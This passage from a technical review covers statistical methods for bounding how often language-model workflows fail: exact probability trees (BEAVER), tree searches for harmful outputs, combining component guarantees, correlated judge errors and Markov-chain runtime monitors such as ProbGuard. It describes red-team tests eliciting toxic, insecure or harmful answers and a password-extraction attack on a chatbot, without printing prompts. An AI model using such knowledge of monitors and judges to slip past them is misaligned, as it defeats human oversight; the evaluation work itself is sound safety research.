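*BEAVER* proves that expanding the most probable text first reaches any given tolerance in the fewest possible forward passes. The proof relies on the fact that adding a token never makes a text more probable, so if an unfinished text has probability above ε, all its beginnings do too. Any method that builds the tree one forward pass at a time must expand every unfinished text with probability above ε to reach the tolerance, and the most-probable-first rule expands only these. At each length, fewer than 1/ε texts can have probability above ε, so a length limit of L tokens means fewer than L/ε passes.

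The theorem does not show that this order narrows the bounds fastest. Suppose one branch has probability 0.5 and continues in a hundred equally likely ways, while another has probability 0.3 and ends at the next token. The rule expands the first branch, which resolves no probability yet, although a single pass on the second would resolve 0.3.

Gross and colleagues check a truncated process that is a similar tree, in which the discarded tokens at each step lead to an end state. For five-token continuations of "The player won because" by Mistral-7B, they kept tokens covering about 80% of the probability at each step, up to 15 tokens. The tree had about 260,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. Keeping exactly 80% at each of five steps would leave about a third of the total probability inside the tree. In a test with two-token outputs from Gemma-2B, raising the maximum number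 of tokens kept per step from 9 to 32,000 increased the calculated probability of a text about men from 0.004 to 0.005. Counting the discarded probability as unresolved, as *BEAVER* does, would turn such results into valid bounds for the full model.

### Tests on five models

The researchers tested *BEAVER* on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. There were three tasks, each with 300 prompts that combined an ordinary benchmark request with instructions designed to provoke a violation:

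- In the privacy task, the model sees five people's email addresses and has to supply a sixth. The answer is a violation if it contains an address from a set of leaked Enron emails. Answers had at most 16 tokens.
- In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program just before a line that the benchmark labels insecure, and a set of pattern-matching rules judges the result. Answers had at most 32 tokens.
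- In the toxicity task, the model continues a sentence and a classifier scores the text, again with at most 32 tokens.

The program certified a prompt as "risky" if the lower bound on the probability of a violation was above 10%, and as "safe" if the upper bound was below 10%. It left all other prompts uncertified. In the toxicity task, it certified 969 of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt as risky, 7.6 times as many as a sampling method did with the same limit on forward passes. In the code task, it certified 1.2 times as many as the sampling method did. In the privacy task, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling method needed about 13 times as many passes.

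The factor of 7.6 depends heavily on the sampling method. The baseline draws complete answers at random, looks up the probability of each *distinct* answer, and adds it to the safe or unsafe total. If it draws 78 different toxic answers, each with a probability of one in a million, it proves only that the probability of a toxic answer is at least 0.000078. A tester who counted failures in the same sample would find 78 out of 78 and estimate that probability as close to 1.

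The limit of 2,500 forward passes allows 78 answers of 32 tokens each. Under the binomial formula, 13 or more violations would show with 95% confidence that the violation probability exceeds 10%, and three or fewer would show that it is below 10%. Requiring 20 violations for each "risky" verdict would give at least 95% confidence that all such verdicts on 300 prompts are correct. For Gemma-3-12B, the tree puts the average violation probability in the toxicity task at 0.683 or more, or about 53 violations in 78 answers. Counting violations in sampled answers would therefore probably have identified most of these prompts as risky within the same limit.

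*BEAVER* describes its baseline as the verifier that sampling-based evaluation provides, but evaluators who sample usually count failures. The comparison is fair for a tester who needs bounds that are certain to hold, but it does not show that the tree is more efficient for a tester who accepts a 5% chance that a bound is wrong.

### How small the unresolved part can become

A 10% threshold for violation probability is high, since a call that produced a wrong payment 9% of the time would count as safe. The tester can choose any threshold, but certifying a low one requires the unresolved probability R to be even lower. For Qwen3-4B in the code task, R fell slowly as the tolerance decreased.

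| Tolerance ε | Average unresolved probability | Average forward passes per prompt | Prompts still open, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in tolerance takes about five times as many passes and reduces the unresolved probability by a bit over a third. By crude extrapolation, reducing the average unresolved probability to 0.003 would take about five billion passes per prompt. Sampling 1,000 answers takes at most 32,000 passes and, if no violation is found, gives an upper bound of 0.003 on the probability of a violation with 95% confidence.

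To save memory and time, the program also discards the least probable tokens at each step and adds their probability to the unresolved part. In the main experiments, this discarded probability averaged 0.024 in the code task and 0.018 in the toxicity task. The average upper bound on the violation probability could not have been below these values, even if the program had resolved every text it kept.

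Harmless answers can be especially hard to certify because a model can phrase them in many ways. The researchers also tested a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and gave the program 301 pieces of reasoning that ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. The program certified the answer that followed as safe in only one case, because most of the probability was spread across wordings whose individual probabilities were below the tolerance.

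Lists are much shorter for outputs with little variation. In the privacy task, the program needed only 15 to 26 passes per prompt, depending on the model, and left at most 0.043 unresolved on average. An extractor that writes an amount and an account number in a fixed format is more like this task than like free text. A checker that can answer only "pass" or "reject", each a single token, needs one pass and leaves nothing unresolved.

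The bounds also depend on the sampling settings. The main results apply to temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. Qwen3-4B was also tested on the code task at temperature 0.7 with only the most probable tokens allowed (at most 20, and only as many as needed to reach 80% of the probability). With these settings, the average unresolved probability fell from 0.248 to 0.011, and the number of passes fell from 1,134 to 305. A company that uses such settings can verify the narrower distribution directly, but the bounds then apply only to those settings.

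The calculation also relies on the probabilities the server returns, which can vary slightly between runs, as expected from the rounding effects described earlier. When the researchers repeated the verification of Qwen3-4B, between 3 and 6 of the 300 verdicts changed. The bounds contain no sampling error, but a verdict close to the threshold can still depend on how the server computed the probabilities.

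### Lower bounds from a partial tree

A tester who only wants to show that a model is dangerous can ignore most of the tree. Nazeri and colleagues add up the probabilities of the harmful texts they find for a given prompt. This total is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm, regardless of how the search chose its branches, because any harmful text left unexplored could only increase it. The search also returns the harmful texts, which developers can use to retrain the model.

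A search mainly for harmful texts cannot show that a model is safe. If it finds none, the lower bound on the failure probability is zero, which rules out no possible value. An upper bound would have to include all the probability that the search left unresolved, and this kind of search is not designed to reduce that amount.

In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named one of three acids. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The tree search found some and gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from the samples ran from 0 to 0.052, so the true probability could have been a hundred thousand times the lower bound.

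When harmful answers are more common, sampling can give a much better lower bound. Llama-3.1-8B named a Wi-Fi hacking tool in about 10% of sampled answers to one request, and the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval was 0.027. With the same number of tokens, the tree search gave a lower bound of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Presumably the harmful answers had many different wordings, and a short search can list only a few of them.

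A very small positive lower bound may also be of little use to the tester. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if the software excludes no tokens, every text within the length limit is possible. Nazeri and colleagues allowed only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step, so a positive bound proves that a harmful answer is possible even with this restriction. But some of their bounds are below 10⁻³⁰, and an event of that probability would not be a practical concern over any plausible number of uses.

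*BEAVER* compares its approach with its own implementation of this method on 50 prompts per task, with two models. Given about the same budget as *BEAVER*, or somewhat more, this method certified 6 and 20 prompts as risky in the toxicity task, against 8 and 47 for *BEAVER*. In the code task it certified 12 and 13, against 19 and 18. The comparison used the 10% threshold, but Nazeri and colleagues designed their method mainly for much rarer failures.

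*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) applies the same principle to models that reproduce passages from their training data almost word for word. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of promising partial texts at each length. The method uses a modified beam search to find versions close to the original passage and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces any such version, and computing it takes far fewer model evaluations than ordinary sampling would.

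### Why whole workflows resist listing

Long outputs are the most obvious obstacle. *BEAVER* used answers of at most 32 tokens and lists longer ones as the next step. An agent's plan or a generated program can run to thousands of tokens, and the number of texts above a given tolerance grows with length and variety.

Several model calls in a row make the problem worse. In the payment workflow, each possible extraction gives the checker a different prompt, so the tester needs a separate checker tree for each extraction. If every call had 20 outputs worth following, a run with six calls would have 20⁶, or 64 million, paths.

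The unresolved probability accumulates as well. If the extractor and the checker each leave 4% unresolved, the first two calls together leave 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. The upper bound on p then cannot be lower than 0.078, which is more than 14 times the true value for version B. A one-word checker avoids its own 4%, but the extractor's 4% alone is still seven times the true value.

Tools and people add branches with unknown probabilities, such as which page a web search returns or how a customer replies. The tester can treat these branches as open choices and calculate the worst case. But if one possible search result always leads to an unsafe action, the worst-case probability of an unsafe action is 1, even if that result almost never appears.

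*BEAVER* also does not work when a provider hides the token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models and developers testing their own models. If an interface showed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, a tester could still get valid bounds by counting all other tokens as unresolved, but the upper bound might be too high to be useful.

### Exact bounds within a call and sampling across prompts

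*BEAVER* estimates what share of a prompt distribution is risky by drawing prompts at random and listing the outputs for each one. In the code task, its program certified 155 of the 300 prompts drawn as risky for Llama-3.3-70B. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.459 to 0.574 for the share of prompts that the program would certify as risky.

Only the lower end applies to the true share of risky prompts, because the program left 120 prompts open and some of those may be risky too. To get an upper bound, the tester would have to count the open prompts as risky, for a total of 275 out of 300. For Qwen3-4B in the privacy task, the program left no prompts open, so both ends of the interval, 0.452 and 0.568, apply to the true share.

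The mixed method can also give an upper bound on the average failure probability of a call. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 invoices and the tree shows that the extractor's error probability is at most b for each of them. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of all invoices can have an error probability above b. Even if the extractor always misreads those, the average error probability is at most

b + 0.003.

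The 0.003 comes from the limited number of invoices, so making b smaller does not remove it. If b is one in a million, the result is almost the same as the bound after 1,000 ordinary runs without an error, and the ordinary runs take less computation. Exact bounds help more when a company uses a fixed set of prompts small enough to check completely, because then the company doesn't have to sample prompts.

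Sampling can also be used within a single call, where a reasoning model's reasoning may be too long to list but the answer after it may be short. The researchers sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of 10 prompts per task from two reasoning models, then used *BEAVER* to bound the answer that followed each one.

In the code task, the researchers looked at cases where the code drafted during the reasoning passed the security rules. The program certified the answer that followed as risky in 11 of 49 such cases for one model and 80 of 164 for the other. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft passed only because it stopped just before the insecure line, which the answer then added. For the first model, 9 of the 10 prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others, so an exact bound for one piece of reasoning may not hold for the prompt as a whole.

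The same approach works for a workflow that ends in a short decision. Suppose the payment checker answers with a single token and gives "pass" a probability of 0.10 for every wrong extraction. To estimate the chance of a wrong payment at the first attempt, the tester can run the extractor, compare its output with the invoice, and read the checker's probability of "pass" instead of sampling a verdict. A wrong extraction then scores 0.10 and a correct one scores 0.

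The average score is still 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, but its variance falls from about 0.0020 to 0.0002, so 1,000 runs give an estimate as precise as about 10,000 ordinary ones. An upper confidence bound improves less, because it must still allow for a kind of wrong extraction that never appeared in the test and that the checker would always pass. After 1,000 runs, such extractions could still make up as much as 0.3% of the total.

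## Combining guarantees for separate components

A company that already has test results for its extractor and its checker may want to combine those results into a bound on p without testing the whole workflow again. Whether it can depends on which component failures lead to an unsafe state and how often those failures coincide.

### Series and redundancy

Components are in series if a failure of any one makes the run unsafe. They are redundant if the run becomes unsafe only when all of them fail. Suppose two components each fail in 10% of runs.

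| Arrangement | Lowest possible p | p if failures are independent | Highest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 10% (they always fail together) | 19% | 20% (they never fail together) |
| Redundancy | 0% (they never fail together) | 1% | 10% (they always fail together) |

For m components with failure probabilities p₁, …, p_m, the limits are

series: max(p₁, …, p_m) ≤ p ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + p_m)

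redundancy: max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ p ≤ min(p₁, …, p_m).

These are the Fréchet bounds, the narrowest possible given only the separate probabilities. The upper limit for series is also called the union bound.

If the two failures are positively correlated, so that one makes the other more likely, the independence formula overestimates p in series and underestimates it with redundancy. In series, the assumption is therefore cautious, but it is hardly needed, because the union bound gives 20% instead of 19% without it. With redundancy, the assumption can make p look ten times lower than it is, or a thousand times lower if each component fails with probability 10⁻³.

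*GraphFlow* (2026), which describes a system for building automated workflows, gives an example of calls made in series. Attempts to create an order in an electronic health record succeeded 97.08% of the time. Assuming independence, the paper calculates a success rate of about 86% for a workflow with five such calls and 74% for one with ten. Without that assumption, the union bound guarantees rates of at least 85% and 71%. The paper calls its figures an upper bound, but the success rate could be as high as 97% if failures coincided, for example because one outage made every call in a run fail.

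### Correlated errors in language models

Suppose the company adds a second checker to the payment workflow and pays only if both approve. If each checker misses 10% of wrong extractions, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent and up to 10% if not. For two checkers with the same error rate e, and a correlation φ between their errors, the probability that both miss a wrong extraction is

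e² + φ · e(1 − e).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. With a correlation of 0.39, the two payment checkers would both miss 4.5% of wrong extractions, so the second checker would roughly halve the misses instead of cutting them by a factor of ten. (The models in Kohli's test were wrong about a third of the time, and the correlation may be different for rare errors.)

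Using models from different developers reduces the correlation between judges but does not eliminate it. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

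A majority vote among three models fails when at least two fail. If each model fails 10% of the time, the vote fails 2.8% of the time if the failures are independent and 10% of the time if all three always fail together. If exactly two fail whenever any fail, the vote fails 15% of the time, which is worse than using one model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

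Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, used separate tests of three models to predict how often a vote among them would fail. Each model read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical. For chemicals with several statements, the best model failed in none of its 70 runs, and the others failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70. If the models fail independently, the vote's predicted failure probability is 3.6% to 6.2%, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone. Fitting to the actual votes gave 1.2% to 5.0%. These ranges reflect different prior assumptions and exclude sampling error, so they are not confidence intervals.

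The independence assumption also predicted about three runs in which both weaker models failed, but there were none. This is weak evidence about correlation, because one model failed on only one of the seven chemicals and the other on only three. If those chemicals were chosen at random, there would be no overlap 57% of the time.

The only failed vote occurred because a server error removed one model's answer and one of the remaining two models omitted a hazard statement. The prediction had not accounted for this. The voting step is in series with the models, so if it fails in 5% of cases, p is at least 5% however many models vote. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend testing the voting step, including its fallback, like any other component.

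### Conditional probabilities in the payment workflow

The chain rule gives the probability that two events both happen, whether or not they are independent:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) · Pr(B | A),

where Pr(B | A) is the probability of B among the cases in which A happens. In the payment workflow, the checker's rate of 0.10 is already conditional, because it applies to wrong extractions only. Multiplying the two error rates is therefore correct for the first attempt in both versions.

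The mistake comes with the retries. Version A's result of 0.00214 uses the 2% error rate at every attempt, but in version B the rate rises to 27% after one rejection and 87% after two. A run reaches the second attempt with probability 0.067 and the third with probability 0.01865, so

p = 0.002 + 0.067 × 0.269 × 0.10 + 0.01865 × 0.869 × 0.10 ≈ 0.00542.

The union bound gives a valid answer without these conditional rates. If the workflow made three attempts on every invoice, each attempt would have probability 0.002 of producing a wrong extraction that the checker passes, so the probability of at least one such error would be at most 0.006. The real workflow stops earlier and can only make fewer of these errors, so p is at most 0.006 in both versions. This assumes the measured rates also hold for later attempts, which may not be true if the extractor sees the rejection and changes its approach.

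Multiplying is also valid if each factor is a lower bound that holds whatever happened earlier. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, apply this to conversations with an attacker who can make small changes to a set of reference messages. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, whatever the earlier turns contained, the whole conversation is safe with probability at least about 0.60 over 10 turns and 0.36 over 20.

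Liu, Chong and colleagues also propose replacing the 0.95 with β, the lowest probability that a turn both stays safe and keeps most of its distance from an unsafe state. They say this improves the bound when β is larger than the lowest probability that a turn stays safe. But β cannot be larger, because every turn that meets both conditions stays safe.

### Testing a component on the inputs it receives

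The checker's 10% miss rate applies to the mistakes that this extractor makes. Suppose a tester creates wrong extractions by changing random digits, and the checker misses only 1% of them. The extractor's real mistakes may be harder to catch, for instance because both models misread the same smudged digit. Using the 1% rate would then make the calculated p ten times too low. Collecting 1,000 real mistakes from an extractor with a 2% error rate takes about 50,000 invoices, so realistic component tests can require a lot of data.

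*Maat* (2026), which proposes checks at the handovers between agents, explains why errors can grow along a chain. Later agents may accept a wrong value as correct and produce output consistent with it, as when an invented discount leads to an incorrect invoice. The paper therefore describes multiplying the success rates of successive steps as useful only for intuition.

Earlier steps can also remove the information that a check needs. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied financial analysis by chains of agents in which each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Without a check, 60.7% of false claims survived to the end, and a check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%. The paper attributes this to earlier agents having turned checkable figures into confident narrative. Testing the same check on the original figures would probably have given a much better result, but that result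 would not apply to the check at the end of the chain.

### The statistical price of separate tests

Suppose a workflow has three components in series, and each passes 1,000 tests without a failure. To have 95% confidence in all three bounds together, the tester can divide δ = 0.05 equally among them. Each component's bound is then 1 − (0.05/3)^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0041, and the union bound for the workflow is 0.0123. Testing the whole workflow 1,000 times without a failure gives a bound of 0.0030. Reaching 0.0030 with three separate bounds takes about 4,100 tests per component, all without a failure.

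A tester who needs only the total can avoid most of this price. If the three sets of tests are independent of one another, the probability that all 3,000 are clean is

(1 − p₁)^1000 · (1 − p₂)^1000 · (1 − p₃)^1000 ≤ e^(−1000(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)).

This is below 5% whenever p₁ + p₂ + p₃ exceeds 0.0030, so a set of tests with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.0030 on the sum and therefore on p. The tests must be independent, which the tester can arrange, but the components' failures in real runs can be correlated. Replacing each complete run still takes three component tests.

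Testing redundant components separately can give a much lower bound on their joint failure rate if they fail independently. Suppose two checkers each catch 1,000 out of 1,000 wrong extractions, and the tester divides δ between them. Each miss rate is then at most 0.0037. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, a bound that would otherwise take about 220,000 tests of the pair without a miss. Butler and Finelli rejected this independence assumption for multiple versions of a program. Without it, the second checker's tests don't improve the bound, and the best available is the 0.0030 from one checker alone.

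The extra tests let the company reuse results. If it replaces the third component in a chain, the test results for the first two remain valid as long as their inputs stay the same. If it replaces the extractor, it also has to retest the checker, which then receives different mistakes. Component tests also make faults easier to locate, because a failed test shows which component is responsible, whereas someone has to work that out after a wrong payment in a test of the whole workflow.

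### Assume–guarantee contracts

Engineers can write down what each component relies on as a probabilistic assume–guarantee contract, which states that if an assumption about the component's inputs holds, its output meets a guarantee with a specified probability. In the three-layer design of Bensalem and colleagues, each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. In their example of a care-home robot, the first layer guarantees that the plan visits only authorised rooms. Given such a plan, the second guarantees that the robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified. Under those conditions, the third guarantees that there are no collisions.

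The system is safe if all three guarantees hold, so the layers are in series. Bensalem and colleagues assign the layers illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 and give four formulas for the probability that the system is safe.

| Formula | Additional information needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three probabilities, minus 2 | None | 0.770 |
| The same, plus the probability of joint failure for each pair of layers | Joint failures of pairs (0.02 each) | 0.830 |
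| Inclusion–exclusion | Joint failures of pairs and of all three (0.004) | 0.826 |
| Chain rule | Success of each layer when the earlier ones succeed (0.94 and 0.96) | 0.857 |

The first formula is the union bound, expressed as a probability of safety. Multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.787.

The second formula is supposed to be a lower bound, but its value is higher than the exact 0.826. It adds back the overlap of every pair, which counts triple failures too often and makes it an upper bound on safety. Adding back only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound of 0.81. The third and fourth formulas are both exact, so they should agree. They differ because the inputs are inconsistent. If the first two layers fail together with probability 0.02, the second succeeds in 0.87/0.95, or 91.6%, of the cases where the first succeeds, not 94%.

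Bensalem and colleagues prefer the chain rule but admit that its conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. They describe the four formulas as "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". The conditional probabilities can be estimated from complete runs, but the same runs also give a direct bound on p, so the contracts are then useful mainly for locating faults and reusing results. Reuse is limited because all the probabilities must be estimated again from new runs after an update to the underlying model.

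If several layers use the same model, one weakness may make them fail together. Bensalem and colleagues say that assuming the layers fail independently is then pessimistic. This is true for layers in series, but the assumption is dangerously optimistic if a later layer is supposed to catch an earlier one's mistakes.

### Repetition with a judge

A workflow can also use redundancy by asking the same model several times and letting a judge choose an answer. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, analyse this for tasks with a fixed input and a clear criterion for a correct answer. Let s be the probability that one attempt is correct, a the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If all calls are independent, the probability that the judge accepts none of N answers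 is

(1 − s·a − (1 − s)·b)^N.

This probability falls exponentially with N. Rautenberg and Schippkus call it the probability that the pipeline fails, but under that definition an accepted wrong answer is a success, so a judge that accepted everything would reduce the failure probability to zero at the first attempt.

The probability of choosing a wrong answer depends on the judge. In the experiments, Qwen3-4B had to return the word at a given position in a sentence, such as the seventh. It was correct 33% to 59% of the time on the three tasks. The judge was a program that took the true verdict and reversed it with probability 0.25. On the hardest task, the formula gives a 0.5% probability that the judge accepts none of ten answers, but about 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, and more attempts do not change this share. Adding a majority vote of 17 independent judge calls reduces it to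 about 0.8%. The observed rates matched the formulas over 10,000 simulated runs per setting.

Rautenberg and Schippkus conclude that the independence assumption is appropriate, at least for these simple tasks. The experiments support this for the model's answers, but the setup itself made the judge's errors independent. Suppose a real judge gives the same verdict every time it sees a given answer, and accepts one quarter of the wrong answers and three quarters of the correct ones. All 17 votes would then agree, and about 40% of the chosen answers would still be wrong.

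*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tests a similar method with real models as judges. A model writes an answer, n judges vote on it, and the model tries again until at least k of them approve. With six judges and a threshold of four, the failure rate on a maths problem with a misleading user fell from 62% to 15.6%. In a test where a customer tried to get a chatbot to reveal a password, the failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%. The checked maths answers cost 6.6 times as much as unchecked ones.

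Using an average approval rate for wrong answers makes the method look safer than it is. Suppose checkers approve half of the wrong answers with probability 0.4 and never approve the other half. The average is 0.2, which predicts that 1.7% of wrong answers get at least four votes out of six. The true share is 9.0%, because the half that checkers sometimes approve gets through far more often than the average predicts. For the password test, Watts and Sokol predicted a failure rate of 2.2% from averages and 4.2% from separate approval rates for each sampled answer. The measured rate was between the two.

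They prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with cost if some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one, but acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is so large. They forecast a failure rate of one in a trillion for the maths problem, at 109 times the original cost, based on 100 sampled answers. A sample of that size can easily miss a convincing wrong answer that makes up 1% of the model's output.

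Repetition also helps only if the extractor has a real chance of giving a correct answer. In version B, it has no chance on a hard invoice, so with unlimited retries the company would eventually pay every hard invoice wrongly, and p would rise from 0.00542 to 0.02.

### Tracing errors through a workflow graph

Workflows with branches need a calculation that follows every path an error can take. In *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflows*, Dixon, Nortier and Noguer i Alonso (2026) compare a workflow with an approved reference version. They assign each component a limit on how far its behaviour can differ from the reference, and each connection a limit on how much it can multiply a difference. If a component's difference is at most 0.02, and the two connections between it and the final decision multiply differences by at most 0.5 and 0.8, it contributes at most 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008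 to the difference in the final decision. Adding the contributions over all components and paths gives a bound on that difference, and the components with the largest contributions are the first to check.

If the final output is either "safe" or "unsafe", this bound can limit how far p exceeds the reference workflow's failure probability. But each component's limit must hold for every input it might receive, which a finite sample cannot establish when the inputs are text. In 35,000 simulated cases with known faults, the method never approved a workflow that it should have stopped. On a financial benchmark, adding the method to a model reduced the number of unsafe cases released from 452 of 660 to 8, while still releasing all 540 safe cases.

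In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate, rather than bound, how errors spread. They run the same task with and without an inserted error, measure how much each agent's input and output change, and combine these measurements along the workflow. Across three models and six kinds of workflow, predicted and measured sensitivity to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the intermediate steps. The method cannot provide a bound on p, because its scores measure changes in text and a rank correlation shows only that their order is about right. The scores were still useful for deciding where to intervene. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent the method selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, with 16% more tokens.

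## Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

A failure count uses only whether each run failed, but the log also records which states the workflow passed through and in what order. From many logs, an analyst can estimate how often each state leads to every other state, use these frequencies as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, and calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state from any state in the chain.

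The main benefit of a Markov chain is that it can estimate the risk of a run still in progress. A company may know that its overall p is 0.5%, but it is more useful to learn that the current run has a 5% chance of ending badly while someone can still stop it. The company can also use the chain to answer new questions from old records, such as what would happen if the workflow allowed five attempts instead of three. Both uses assume that the next state depends only on the present one, and the payment workflow shows how wrong the results can be when it does not.

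### From records to transition probabilities

The full state of a run includes the whole conversation so far, so two runs would rarely share a state, and there would be too few repeated transitions to estimate their probabilities. The analyst therefore reduces each state to a few yes-or-no facts, a step called abstraction. With k facts there are at most 2^k abstract states, so two facts give at most 4 and ten give at most 1,024.

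ProbGuard, a monitor for language-model agents, uses this method. Wang and Sun (2025) first presented it in August 2025 as *Pro2Guard*, and the 2026 revision uses the new name. In one of its examples, a household robot must never run the microwave with a fork inside. To describe the state, it is enough to record whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. Of 184 recorded moves out of the initial state, 31 led to the same next state, so the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or about 17%.

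Once every move has a probability, PRISM can calculate the risk from each state. In the example, the chance of eventually reaching the unsafe state is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. The user set a limit of 0.05, so the monitor intervenes when the fork goes in, two steps before the unsafe state. The chain stays fixed during use, so the monitor can calculate all the risks in advance and look them up. This cuts the delay per decision from 430 milliseconds to between 5 and 28 milliseconds for chains of up to 16 states.

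The facts have to be observable during the run. A simulator can report where the fork is. In the payment workflow, the most useful fact would be whether the extraction is wrong, but the monitor cannot detect that directly, which is why the company needs a checker. The monitor can only use facts such as "the checker has already rejected an extraction".

### Moves that never appear in the records

Suppose the records contain 30 moves out of a state with three possible successors, and the counts are 20, 10 and 0. The observed frequencies give a move to the third successor a probability of zero. If only that move leads to the unsafe state, the calculated risk is also zero.

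Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a constant α to every count. If n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i the number of all moves out of i, and k the number of possible successors, the estimate is

(n_ij + α) / (n_i + kα).

ProbGuard uses α = 1, which gives the unseen move a probability of 1/33, or 3.0%. Moves that the user has declared impossible keep a probability of zero, so if the user is wrong about a move, the model omits any risk that comes from it.

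The 3.0% comes entirely from the choice of α. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) calculates α from the data so that smoothing adds at most a tenth of the permitted statistical error. For a permitted error of 0.1, this rule gives α = 0.05 here, and the unseen move gets a probability of 0.17%. Neither estimate is an upper confidence bound, which by the Clopper–Pearson method is 9.5% for 0 out of 30.

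Smoothing can therefore leave the calculated p too low. About 12% of campaigns with 1,000 runs of version A contain no wrong payment. If an analyst fits a chain to one of these campaigns, with each attempt ending in a correct payment, a wrong payment, a retry or a handover, smoothing with α = 1 gives p ≈ 0.0010. The true value is 0.00214, and the binomial bound from the same runs is 0.0030.

### How many runs a learned chain needs

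Bazille and colleagues prove "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the value calculated from the learned chain is within ε of the true value. They assume that the system is a Markov chain and that the analyst knows its states.

Bazille and colleagues show that when each transition probability equals its observed frequency, the chain's failure probability from the start is exactly the observed share of failed runs. Estimating p with the chain therefore needs no more runs than plain counting, but it adds nothing to the estimate. The agreement is not evidence that the chain is right, because it follows from arithmetic and holds even for poorly chosen states. Bazille and colleagues also note that the corresponding equality does not hold in general for later states, which a monitor depends on.

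Small errors in individual transition probabilities can cause large errors in the result, for example when a workflow stays in one state for many steps. Suppose that at each step the workflow moves from this state to "safe" with probability 0.001, moves to "unsafe" with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where it is. It ends up unsafe half the time. If the estimates are 0.0015 for "safe" and 0.0005 for "unsafe", each is off by only 0.0005, but the calculated risk is 25% instead of 50%.

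The conditioning number B measures this magnification. For a given outcome, p is the smallest probability of reaching a decided state within ℓ steps, taken over the states where the outcome is still open. B is the largest value of ℓ/p over all the outcomes one might ask about. In the example, each step decides the outcome with probability 0.002, so with ℓ = 1 the ratio is 1/0.002 = 500. The two errors add up to 0.001, so the theorem limits the error in the risk to 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, twice the actual error.

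For a chain that is accurate on every question in a standard temporal logic, including questions nobody had thought of when the data was collected, the number of recorded moves out of each state must be at least (1.1B)² · H, where

H = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (|1/2 − f| − 2ε/3)²].

Here f is the observed frequency of a transition out of the state, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of states with more than one possible successor. The analyst uses the transition that gives the largest H. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and one such state, H lies between 46 and 185. If B is 500, the factor multiplying H is about 300,000, and the state needs at least 14 million visits.

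The condition applies to every state, so a chain with rare states takes more data to learn. Bazille and colleagues tested a 64-state model of nine components that fail and get repaired. Learning its failure probability took 1,386 observed events on average, whereas learning a chain accurate for all questions took 1.87 million, because the state in which all nine components have failed almost never occurs. They suggest that rare-event simulation might help.

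An agent that never restarts produces one long record instead of many short ones. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, prove that the length of record needed to learn the chain depends, for any learning method, on how often the rarest state occurs and how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. An analyst does not know either quantity in advance but can estimate both from the record, with confidence intervals.

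### What ProbGuard achieved

ProbGuard's threshold θ is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, so at θ = 0.9 the monitor acts when the predicted risk exceeds 10%. The 2025 version stated the threshold as a risk, so the same setting appears there as 0.1. The monitor can halt the run or let the agent reconsider after adding a warning to its prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the predicted violation.

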